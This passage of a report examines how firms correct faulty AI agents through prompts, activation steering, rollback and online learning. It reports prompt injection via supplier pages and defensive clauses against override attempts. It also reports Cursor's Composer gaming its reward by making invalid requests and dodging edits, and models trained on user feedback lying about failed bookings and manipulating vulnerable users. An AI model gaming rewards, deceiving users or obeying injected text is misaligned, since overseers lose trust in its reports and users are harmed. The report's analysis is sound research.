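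Cloud services can do much of this work. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) describes a service that lets customers train open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, without managing any machines. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes one that lets customers choose between LoRA and training all the weights. A firm that uses these services needs no chips of its own and has more choice of method than it would with most closed models.

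They do not find the fault, work out its cause, write the examples or check that the corrected agents still forecast demand properly. With a closed model, the developer does much of this for all its customers at once, and has seen many more faults than any one of them. Firms that use the same open model could share a correction by publishing an add-on, but each would again have a reason to wait for another firm to make it. A firm working alone would need its own specialists. Two of them, at 300,000 dollars a year each, would cost 50,000 dollars a month, as much as the fault was costing each of the 100 firms.

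## Prompts, activation steering and rollback as substitutes

A distributor that cannot retrain its purchasing agents, or is waiting for the developer to do so, can still change their behaviour within minutes or hours. It can rewrite their instructions or return to an earlier version of the model. If it holds the weights, it can also use activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it runs. None of these measures changes what the faulty model has learned.

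### How models rank instructions

A purchasing agent reads the distributor's rules, an employee's request and a supplier's web page as one long text. To give the rules priority over the web page, developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which puts instructions from the model's provider first, followed by those from the firm that built the application, those from the user, and finally any text that tools return.

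Guo and colleagues define the ranking as a process of elimination. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the top, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response belongs to both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the distributor forbids orders above 10,000 dollars, an employee asks for 40 compressors, and a supplier's page instructs AI buyers to choose the premium model. If 40 premium compressors cost more than 10,000 dollars, no order can satisfy all three instructions, so the agent should disregard the page. If they don't, no higher-ranked instruction rules them out, so under this definition the agent may follow the page. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which text from tools can inform an agent but has no authority to instruct it.

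Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to handle conflicts between higher- and lower-ranking instructions. Each task had a high-ranking instruction and a short program to check whether the answer obeyed it. A second model wrote the conflicting message, tried it on the model in training and revised it, so the attacks became harder as the model improved. Some tasks only looked forbidden, which discouraged the model from refusing everything. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The training made the model slightly worse at typical chat questions, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

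Models differ greatly in how well they follow the ranking. McCauley and colleagues tested 32 model configurations and found that models upheld the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts with a user, but upheld the user's task in only 69.6% of conflicts with text from a tool. In the tool conflicts, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and one Qwen 3 model scored 5.4%. Opus 4.6 was several releases old by late 2026, so the best current models may handle most direct conflicts of this kind.

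The wording of a prompt also affects how well models follow it. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses telling models to ignore attempts to override a rule, adherence in conflicts with users rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. A detailed warning about tool text raised one Grok model's score on tool conflicts from 31.0% to 88.9%, but left the Qwen model's score unchanged.

A paid endorsement is a different problem, because it usually contains no instruction for the agent to reject. The agent has to recognise that someone paid for the praise and then give it no weight. Telling an agent to ignore something does not always work. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, telling shopping agents to ignore a product's position on the page made no significant difference.

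### Many rules and long tasks

Each time a firm patches a fault with a prompt, it adds another rule, and models follow rules less reliably as the list grows. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models on writing short essays under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20 and 23.8% with 40. With 80 rules it never obeyed them all, and no other model did so in more than 2% of essays. Changing the layout of the rules did not help.

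If a model follows each rule with probability q, and failures are independent, it follows all n rules with probability qⁿ. Even at 99% per rule, only 45% of essays with 80 rules would be perfect. Sonnet 5's results imply that q also fell as the list grew, from about 99.4% with ten rules to 96.5% with 40, so the model broke each rule more than five times as often on the longer list. A distributor that adds 30 rules to fix its agents' minor faults may therefore make them less likely to follow the rule on endorsements.

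The position and repetition of instructions also affect how well models follow them. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews earlier work in which models given a list of 150 to 200 rules broke late rules more often than early ones. In another experiment it reviews, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models met by 22.3 percentage points.

Adherence can also fade during a long task. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found that in 50-turn conversations, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last when models had one rule to follow. It fell by 38% when they had three rules from the start, and by 63% when users introduced the rules one after another. Most of the models were open and of modest size. The best model lost at most 12% with one rule but 40% when the rules accumulated.

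Prohibitions may lose their effect faster than requirements. In Gamage's *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), models read eight formatting rules at the start of a software investigation. Between turns 5 and 16, Mistral Large 3's adherence to a ban on bullet points fell from 73% to 33%, but it still included a required incident number every time. Two other models showed a similar pattern and a fourth did not. A firm that checked only for the incident number would have missed the decline. Repeating the rules before adherence broke down restored it without retraining.

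An agent can also lose a rule completely. When an agent's record of its work grows too long, the surrounding software often replaces the older part with a summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine rules, including a ban on purchases above 100 dollars without approval. None of the models broke a rule while it was in view, but after one round of summarising they broke 30% of them. In a breakdown of these cases, the violation rate was 0% where the summary had kept the rule and 38% where it had dropped it.

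Where a firm puts a rule therefore affects how often the agent breaks it. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user's message and by 45 when it came from the agent's stored memory, but did not rise when it was in the system message, which the software left intact. Copying the rule back in after each summary also reduced violations to zero and took about 47 tokens.

A prompt takes little compute to run, but it uses that compute again on every order. If an instruction adds 200 tokens to what the distributor's agents process for each order, the 100,000 daily orders add 20 million tokens a day. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, processing them takes 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a day. After 15 days, the instruction would have used as much compute as the 125-dollar endorsement patch.

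### Grok in July 2025

Instructions can also cause a fault. In July 2025 Grok, the xAI chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, published antisemitic and pro-Nazi replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes most of xAI's explanation.

According to xAI, the trouble began at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, when an update to the software around the model added a set of outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. The language model had not changed. xAI noticed the replies the next morning and ran experiments that identified three instructions as responsible. The first was to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending politically correct people, the second was to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they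 led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and to echo hateful posts earlier in a thread.

The faulty update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched off Grok's replies on X. The company then deleted the instructions and tested Grok on simulations of the threads that had provoked the worst answers. It also restructured the surrounding software and published the new system prompt. When Grok returned, its account described the episode as a bug that xAI had fixed.

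This explanation may be incomplete. PolitiFact notes that xAI had deliberately changed Grok's public instructions the weekend before, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. New problems appeared with Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July. Willison (2025) records that xAI added a line telling the model to reason independently of the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI also added an instruction meant to stop Grok from picking up the surname "Hitler" from web searches about itself, and later had to extend it with the words "even when asked".

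The July incident was at least the third that year in which a change to Grok's prompt caused trouble. In February, an employee added an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users spotted it in the published prompt, and xAI's chief engineer said in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that the company then reversed it immediately. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how an unauthorised change in May made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations for several hours. A firm that relies on prompts to correct its agents should therefore control who can edit them and test each edit as it would a new model.

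### How activation steering works

At each layer of its calculation, a model represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations. To find the direction associated with a trait, a developer records these activations on two sets of examples, one showing the trait and one not. It then averages each set and subtracts:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it.

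Features common to both sets, such as grammar and subject matter, mostly cancel out. While the model runs, the developer replaces each activation h in the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. The extra computation is negligible, and setting α to zero restores the original model.

Suppose activations consisted of two numbers, which averaged (3, 5) when agents followed paid endorsements and (1, 5) when they ignored them. Then v is the difference, (2, 0), and steering with α = −1 turns an activation of (3, 4) into (1, 4), as intended. But if the page has no endorsement and the activation is already (1, 4), the same steering turns it into (−1, 4), which may be unlike anything the model normally produces. Steering can therefore disrupt ordinary orders while it corrects forbidden ones.

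*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method of steering a 70-billion-parameter model towards honesty lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 16 points because it steered the model too strongly on harmless text. Another method kept the score within about three points of the original.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

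*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two small Gemma 2 models work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary requests. It used 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each. An AI judge gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, addressing the request and fluency. The overall score was their harmonic mean, so an answer that got zero on any of them got zero overall.

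| Method | Model with 2 billion parameters | Model with 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned by training | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting did best on both models and improved greatly with model size, while the basic form of steering did not improve. Stronger steering also made answers less relevant to the request. Sparse autoencoders, which OpenAI used to find the "toxic persona" feature, came last of these methods. However, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that sparse autoencoders could come close to LoRA on the same benchmark if researchers chose and labelled the features more carefully.

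AxBench tests whether a method can add a concept, which may be easier or harder than removing a bad habit. The difference of averages steered poorly in AxBench, but it was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept. A distributor with access to the model's internal signals might do better to use such a direction to flag suspicious orders for review than to change the agents' choices.

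*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that early optimism faded as researchers found that steering was not uniformly reliable. A direction that works with one set of prompts may fail with another, and *SteerCheck* (2026) cites evidence that results also vary between models and methods. Developers can get some warning of poor results. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering tends to work better when the differences between individual pairs of examples all point in roughly the same direction, so that their average represents them well.

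There is little evidence about steering in commercial products. Companies often compress models by storing their weights less precisely, which makes them cheaper to run, but *Steering Under Compression* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely studied steering on compressed models. A steering direction that worked in the developer's laboratory would need retesting on the version the distributor runs.

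### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the same subtraction to character traits such as flattery or a tendency to invent facts. Lambert explains that an automated process generates the examples from only a plain-language description of the trait. A developer can subtract the vector while the model runs, or use it during fine-tuning to keep the model from acquiring the trait.

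The second use, preventative steering, adds the unwanted trait's vector while the model trains. If the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights. The developer then removes the vector before using the model. Inoculation prompting is meant to have a similar effect, but uses words instead of a vector. Follow-up experiments by Chen and Andy Arditi favoured preventative steering because it preserved MMLU scores.

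In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked what else preventative steering changed. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on data that taught flattery or making things up, which raised the traits from 4–34% to 89–100% without steering. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as they increased the steering strength. The steering only partly prevented the traits. At full strength, flattery still ranged from 28% to 76% across the models, and making things up ranged from 70% to 95%.

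The side effects on safety were sometimes larger than the intended effect. When one model was steered against invention, the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, apparently because steering offset damage from the fine-tuning data. Steering against flattery had smaller effects, and their direction differed between safety tests. On one test, the largest model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, but together they show that a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that steering had no other effects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) similarly found that steering barely affected general knowledge but could make models easier to jailbreak.

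When Tang and colleagues subtracted the vectors from running models, the traits fell below 6%. One model's coherence score dropped to 40%, while the others stayed above 89%. These models had not been through the harmful fine-tuning, so the results are weak evidence of how well steering would suppress a fault that training had already put into the weights.

### When a firm can go back

Rollback needs a stored copy of the old model and someone able to run it. A firm using a model with downloadable weights can keep a copy indefinitely, and if it added a correction with LoRA, it can remove the adapter. A firm that rents a closed model can go back only while the developer still offers the old version.

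The old model also has to work with everything that has changed since it was replaced. The distributor may have rewritten its prompts for the new model or changed the format in which its ordering system returns prices. The new agents may have left notes that the old ones misread. Keeping the matching prompts and tool definitions with each version avoids some of these problems, and an occasional practice rollback would reveal the rest.

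Rolling back without interrupting work requires spare computing capacity, because the old model has to load before it can take over. If the distributor switches all 2,000 agents at once, it briefly needs twice the usual capacity. Switching 200 at a time needs only a tenth more, but leaves some faulty agents working for longer. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o. Rolling back also doesn't cancel orders that faulty agents have already placed.

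Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the fault. It worked for GPT-4o because the latest update had introduced the flattery. But ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins was already present, in a milder form, in the version before GPT-5.4. If the purchasing agents' judgement has worsened because sellers learned to write for AI buyers, an older model may be at least as easy to influence.

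The old version may also lack an ability the firm now relies on. Suppose it cannot complete 2% of the distributor's orders. Staff would have to place 2,000 orders a day by hand, which would cost 10,000 dollars a day and prevent only 5,000 dollars of daily harm from forbidden orders. The same rollback would be well worth the cost if the fault were costing 300,000 dollars a day.

Security can rule out a rollback even when the old model does its job well. If a developer had released the hardened GPT-5-Mini and then gone back to the original, robustness against adaptive human attackers would have fallen from 88.2% to 63.8%. Attackers can also study what an update fixed and look for firms that have reversed it. A distributor facing this risk could use the old model for internal work, such as forecasting, and keep the newer one for reading suppliers' pages.

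### Tolerable delay or hidden fault

A quick, imperfect measure can make a long correction lag bearable. Suppose that two days after the fault begins, the distributor adds an instruction that prevents 80% of forbidden orders. Its agents place 76 forbidden orders in the 30 days after the fault begins, instead of 300. The developer gains time to diagnose the fault and evaluate a correction properly, and has less reason to rush out one that might do damage of its own.

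The instruction's success weakens the case for retraining. Before the instruction, forbidden orders cost 5,000 dollars a day, so retraining for 2 million dollars would pay for itself in 400 days. Afterwards they cost 1,000 dollars a day, so it would take 2,000 days, by which time the distributor would surely have replaced the model. The distributor could reasonably rely on the instruction instead, provided it keeps working.

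But a rule in the prompt may stop working without anyone noticing. An employee might delete it while tidying the prompt, or the agents might leave it out of a summary. The developer might also train its next model on the current one's output, which would pass on the fault without the instruction that suppresses it. Anthropic's compiler error surfaced similarly, once engineers removed the workaround that had hidden it.

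Masking is easier to prevent than the fault itself. The distributor can regularly run simulated orders without the instruction to see how often the fault still occurs, and include the same test when it evaluates a new model. A developer can also treat the patch as temporary and remove the cause from future training, as OpenAI did with the goblins. A deploying firm is more tempted to stop at the patch, since it may have no way to remove the cause. It may also not tell the developer about a fault that no longer causes it problems.

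The table compares these measures with retraining.

| Measure | Speed | Cost | What it can correct | Durability | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes, plus testing | A few extra tokens per order | Faults that a clear rule can describe and the model can recognise | Lasts while the rule stays in view; weakens with many rules or long tasks | Any deploying firm |
| Activation steering | Hours, once examples exist | Little compute, but specialist work and testing | Traits with a consistent direction in the activations | Needs checking for each model and each kind of prompt | Whoever runs the model with access to its internal signals |
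| Rollback | Hours to a day | Spare capacity and the loss of newer abilities | Faults that arrived with a recent update | Lasts until the old version is retired or becomes unsafe | The developer, or a firm that can still get the old version |
| Retraining | Weeks to months, including diagnosis and evaluation | From hundreds of dollars of compute to millions in total | Habits that instructions do not shift, given suitable data | Stays in the weights, though later training can undo it | The developer, firms with downloadable weights, and some fine-tuning customers |

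## Learning continuously from deployment feedback

Retraining takes weeks or months when a developer treats each correction as a separate project. Online learning makes retraining routine by updating a model's weights continuously, or at short intervals, using feedback from users or the results of the model's work. Each new version's work then supplies the data for the next update.

According to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), the dominant approach is to train models offline, so a model learns nothing from the work it does after release. A fault that appears just after one release may last until the next, but the developer can choose the training data carefully and spend weeks testing the result. Online learning can respond to a fault within hours and draws on far more data, but nobody has reviewed most of that data, and there is little time for tests.

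In the purchasing example, online learning would help most with the slow drift in judgement. If a daily update removed each day's new drift, the loss would stay at 10,000 dollars a day, or 300,000 dollars over 30 days instead of 4.65 million. Online learning would do little about the rare fault. The agents place about 21,000 orders in five hours, and about two of them are forbidden. An employee who gets suitable goods on time has no reason to complain about a forbidden order.

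### Cursor's Tab and Composer

The coding company Cursor has described two fast loops. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of evidence about which suggestions people want. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

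0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by staying silent unless p is above 25%.

This kind of training works properly only on data from the version being trained. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next update, and each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The version it released in 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

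In March 2026 Cursor announced that it could release an improved version of Composer, its coding agent for longer tasks, as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that in each round Cursor turns billions of tokens from users' sessions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and runs a set of tests. It releases the new version if the tests show no significant regression. In a trial with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%, and the agent responded 10.3% faster.

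Composer also found two ways to exploit its reward. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool requests, such as a garbled command to open a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it was not penalized for code it did not write. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

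In both cases, avoiding a task scored better than failing at it. If success scores 1 and failure scores −1, an agent with a 30% chance of success scores −0.4 on average by trying, so any response that scores zero is better. If the distributor penalised bad orders but left declined ones unscored, its agents would probably learn to decline difficult purchases.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will object, which turns each trick into something like a bug report. This argument is good when users can see the damage, as programmers often can, but much weaker for purchasing, where an employee may never learn that another supplier would have been cheaper.

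### Slower loops

Other companies update less often. GitHub has improved Copilot's equivalent of Tab through several separate releases. Meta released eight versions of the model behind its social chat characters between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that each new version went through a seven-day trial, typically with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the old. Seven of the eight increased how much people used the characters.

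Meta's main reward came from trained annotators, because data on users' behaviour remained noisy even after heavy filtering. The company tried five user signals, including several emoji reactions, but used only two, and only to select training examples. Nie and colleagues consider it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

Researchers are trying to make fast loops available to more firms. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that sits behind an ordinary chat interface, stores agents' work as they do it, and trains the model in the background. If a provider sold such a service, the distributor would not need engineers like Cursor's, but it would still need a signal that separates good orders from bad ones.

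### Why a fast loop can overshoot

Composer's users usually react within an hour. Feedback on purchasing decisions can take much longer, because a firm may not learn that a part is unsuitable until after it arrives. During that delay, the training loop keeps correcting an error that earlier updates may already have removed.

A simple model shows when this becomes a problem. Let e be the error at each update, and let every update remove a fraction g of the error as it stood d updates earlier:

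eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − g × eₜ₋d.

The error dies out only if g is above zero and below

2 sin(π / (2(2d + 1))).

*Stability of a Delay Difference System* (Kipnis and Komissarova, 2006) reports that Levin and May established this limit in 1976. The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one update and about 0.62 with a delay of two.

Suppose suppliers that advertise heavily deserve 40% of the distributor's orders but get 50%, and the feedback is two updates old. The table shows their share of orders when each update removes 80% (above the limit) or 30% of the measured error.

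| Updates so far | Share of orders, removing 80% | Share of orders, removing 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 47.0% |
| 2 | 34.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| 4 | 24.4% | 38.9% |
| 5 | 29.2% | 37.7% |
| 6 | 40.4% | 37.4% |
| 7 | 52.9% | 37.7% |
| 8 | 61.5% | 38.4% |

With the larger steps, the first update almost corrects the error. But the next two updates still respond to the original ten-point error, so the agents start avoiding these suppliers, including the good ones. The loop then overcorrects in the other direction, and after eight updates the error is twice as large as at the start. With the smaller steps, the share dips slightly below 40% and then settles.

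Updating more often does not solve this. If feedback takes 30 days and the distributor updates its agents every five hours, the delay spans 144 updates, and each update can safely remove at most about 1.1% of the measured error. Over 30 days those corrections add up to about 1.6 times the measured error, compared with a limit of 1 for a single monthly update, so updating 144 times as often raises the fastest stable rate of correction by little more than half. To correct its agents much faster, the distributor needs faster feedback, for example from staff who inspect orders on the day the agents place them.

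The limit is lower still if correcting one behaviour disturbs another. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, analyses this for two errors when the correction points in slightly the wrong direction. With a delay of one update, a correction 30 degrees off lowers the limit from 1 to 0.68.

A similar pattern appears in large-scale training, where developers often keep chips busy by letting a model learn from attempts that a slightly older version produced. *At Stability's Edge* (2019) derived that training step size should be inversely proportional to this delay. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found roughly the same relationship in reinforcement learning for language models, but notes that smaller steps sometimes only postpone a collapse. Short delays can be harmless, however. In *DORA* (2026), answers that were one update old were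 correct less often than fresh ones (55.6% against 58.9%), but the gap disappeared in comparisons of equally difficult problems.

The simple model has no noise, a fixed delay and a correct answer that never changes, whereas a purchasing agent's errors are hard to measure and the set of good suppliers changes. The developer in the model also ignores corrections that have not yet taken effect. A developer that tracks these corrections can wait to see their effects before making another.

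### Feedback that rewards pleasing people

A stable feedback loop can still train agents towards the wrong goal. The distributor is the principal, but the agents' ratings will probably come from the employees who request goods. They may prefer an agent that orders their favourite brand without asking about the price. User ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery in a similar way.

Meta measured the effects of training directly on such a signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a Llama model to earn heart emojis, which users gave to about one message in 1,000. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. The table compares two of these versions with one that had the same training without the hearts reward.

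| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model trained most heavily on hearts began saying goodbye even when users weren't ending the conversation. Han and colleagues also found that their hearts predictor sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom reward them.

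Training on user feedback can also produce deception that looks deliberate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the model tried to book a trip but the tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users described harmful temptations, such as drug use, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement to give in, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

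Ordinary safeguards did not work well. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up to 75% of it. When a second model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking model stopped lying about its failures but learned to talk people out of travelling instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated users were sometimes unrealistic. The background stories of the susceptible users described them as gullible, although the result did not depend on this description.

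*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might weaken people's own judgement, for example by agreeing that others were persecuting them or by writing their personal messages in full. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to weaken their judgement. This suggests that training on user ratings could make the problem worse, though the study does not show that such training caused it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites studies in which models became more persuasive after being trained on whether they had convinced people.

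For the distributor, the equivalent of the failed booking would be an agent that reports a late order as on schedule, and it might do so only to managers who never check. Outsiders could also abuse the feedback process, since *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread false information to everyone. The distributor can reduce these risks by rewarding the agent for outcomes it verifies itself, such as prices and delivery dates, but these outcomes take longer to arrive than a rating.

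### Models that change their own data

Even honest, verified outcomes may depend on what the agents did. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction "performative" if it influences what it predicts. Their example is a bank that expects a customer to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the results, the data seem to confirm the original prediction.

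A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its deployment produces would return the same model. A stable model may still not be the best one possible, because a different model would have produced different data. If purchasing agents send most orders to one supplier, that supplier may become more reliable because it can afford to hold more stock. The records will then support the agents' choice, even if a rival would have done better with the same orders.

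Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining settles down. Let ε measure how far the data shift when the weights change, γ the minimum curvature of the loss, and β how quickly the loss's gradient can change. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The data must not change too much in response to the model. The proof requires a bowl-shaped loss, which large language models do not have, so it gives no guarantee for an AI worker.

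A more recent result also covers strong reactions. Suppose agents rate a supplier's reliability and later observe a reliability of 3 + k × rating. The 3 reflects the supplier's own quality, and k reflects the effect of receiving more orders. The agents use each observation as their next rating. If k is 0.5, ratings that start at zero go to 3, 4.5 and 5.25 and approach 6. If k is 1.5, they go to 3, 7.5 and 14.25 and keep growing.

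Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a penalty on large predictions can stop this growth. With a penalty of strength δ, each new rating becomes

(3 + k × old rating) / (1 + δ).

With k at 1.5 and δ at 2, the ratings are successively 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. That is well below the reliability of 6 that the agents would observe, but a supplier with twice the underlying quality ends up with twice the rating. The ranking is therefore right as long as extra orders affect all suppliers equally, but it may be wrong if they help some more than others.

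A developer can also estimate k from two updates. In the first example, the rating rises by 3 and then by 1.5, so k is 1.5/3, or 0.5, and the developer can calculate the final value of 6 without waiting for it. This stops working if conditions change between the updates, as they would if sellers kept rewriting their pages for AI buyers.

### Safeguards and the speed they cost

The simplest safeguard is to make each update small, but this slows correction. With no delay, a loop that removes 30% of an error per update needs seven updates to remove 90% of it, or 35 hours at Composer's pace. A loop that removes 10% per update needs 22, or more than four days. *Stale but Stable* (2026) proposes a version for reinforcement learning that slows correction less, because it tightens the limit on updates only where the data are old.

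Developers also limit how far the model can move from a reference model, usually with a penalty based on the KL divergence between the two, although this does little to prevent forgetting. If the reference is the version that last passed a full evaluation, the penalty limits the total change since then but also hinders corrections that need to be large. If the reference moves with every update, many small changes can add up to a large one. As a compromise, Meta used a running average of earlier versions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) adds that one common estimate of this divergence becomes extremely noisy when the two models are far apart, which is when a developer most needs it, and Cursor uses a different estimate.

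Running fixed tests before each release adds time. Cursor's tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work, and fit within the five-hour cycle. But a test for the distributor's rare fault would need 30,000 orders, which would occupy all the agents for about seven hours. Repeating it every five hours would take 144,000 test orders a day, more than the 100,000 real ones.

Comparing each version only with the one before is risky too. If the tests cannot detect a fall of 0.1 percentage points, 144 updates in a month could lower a score by about 14 points without any update failing the tests. The developer should also compare new versions with a fixed older one. Cursor regularly replaces its test tasks with harder ones that better match current work, so it would have to rerun the older version on the new tasks.

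Trials with users catch problems that such tests miss, but Meta's took a week each. One exposed a failure in the twelfth version of its chat model. Meta's reward model preferred that version's answers to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In the trial, people who chatted with the characters did so 2.9% less. The model had learned to score well with the reward model in ways that did not appeal to people. Meta now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%, accepting smaller apparent gains from each update.

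Automatic reversal takes the least time when everything goes well. It rolls back an update if complaints or failed orders pass a set level. If the trigger is too sensitive, it will sometimes reject a good update because of chance variation, but making it less sensitive lets bad updates run for longer. Neither setting would help much with the rare fault. If an update doubled the fault's rate, the agents would place about four forbidden orders in five hours instead of two, and four could easily occur by chance at the old rate. If a habit grows over hundreds of updates, as it could in a loop this fast, the previous version will have it too, so the developer should also keep some much older versions.

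## How slowly corrected versions reach users

A corrected model helps only after it has replaced the faulty one. Cursor runs its own models and can replace them within hours, but many corrections take effect only when customers adopt them. Software security patches are delayed in the same way. Researchers have measured that delay for years, and their results give some idea of what to expect with AI models.

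### How long organisations take to patch

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already exploited. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* takes these figures from Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which covered more than 13,000 organisations.

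The security company Qualys, which supplied data for Verizon's study, counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case, so its results are not directly comparable with Verizon's. The table, based on Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, gives the share of cases still unfixed at various times after CISA listed the flaw.

| Days after listing | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
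| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The results got worse in 2025 even though organisations worked as fast as before. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that the median time from detecting a flaw to fixing it stayed at nine days, but the number of cases grew by 78%, to 527 million. Qualys, which sells automation tools, concludes that only automation can keep up, but other research also points to limited capacity. In Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3*, the typical organisation could fix only about one in ten of the flaws in its systems. AI developers that release corrections more often may run into the same limit if their customers need to test each new version.

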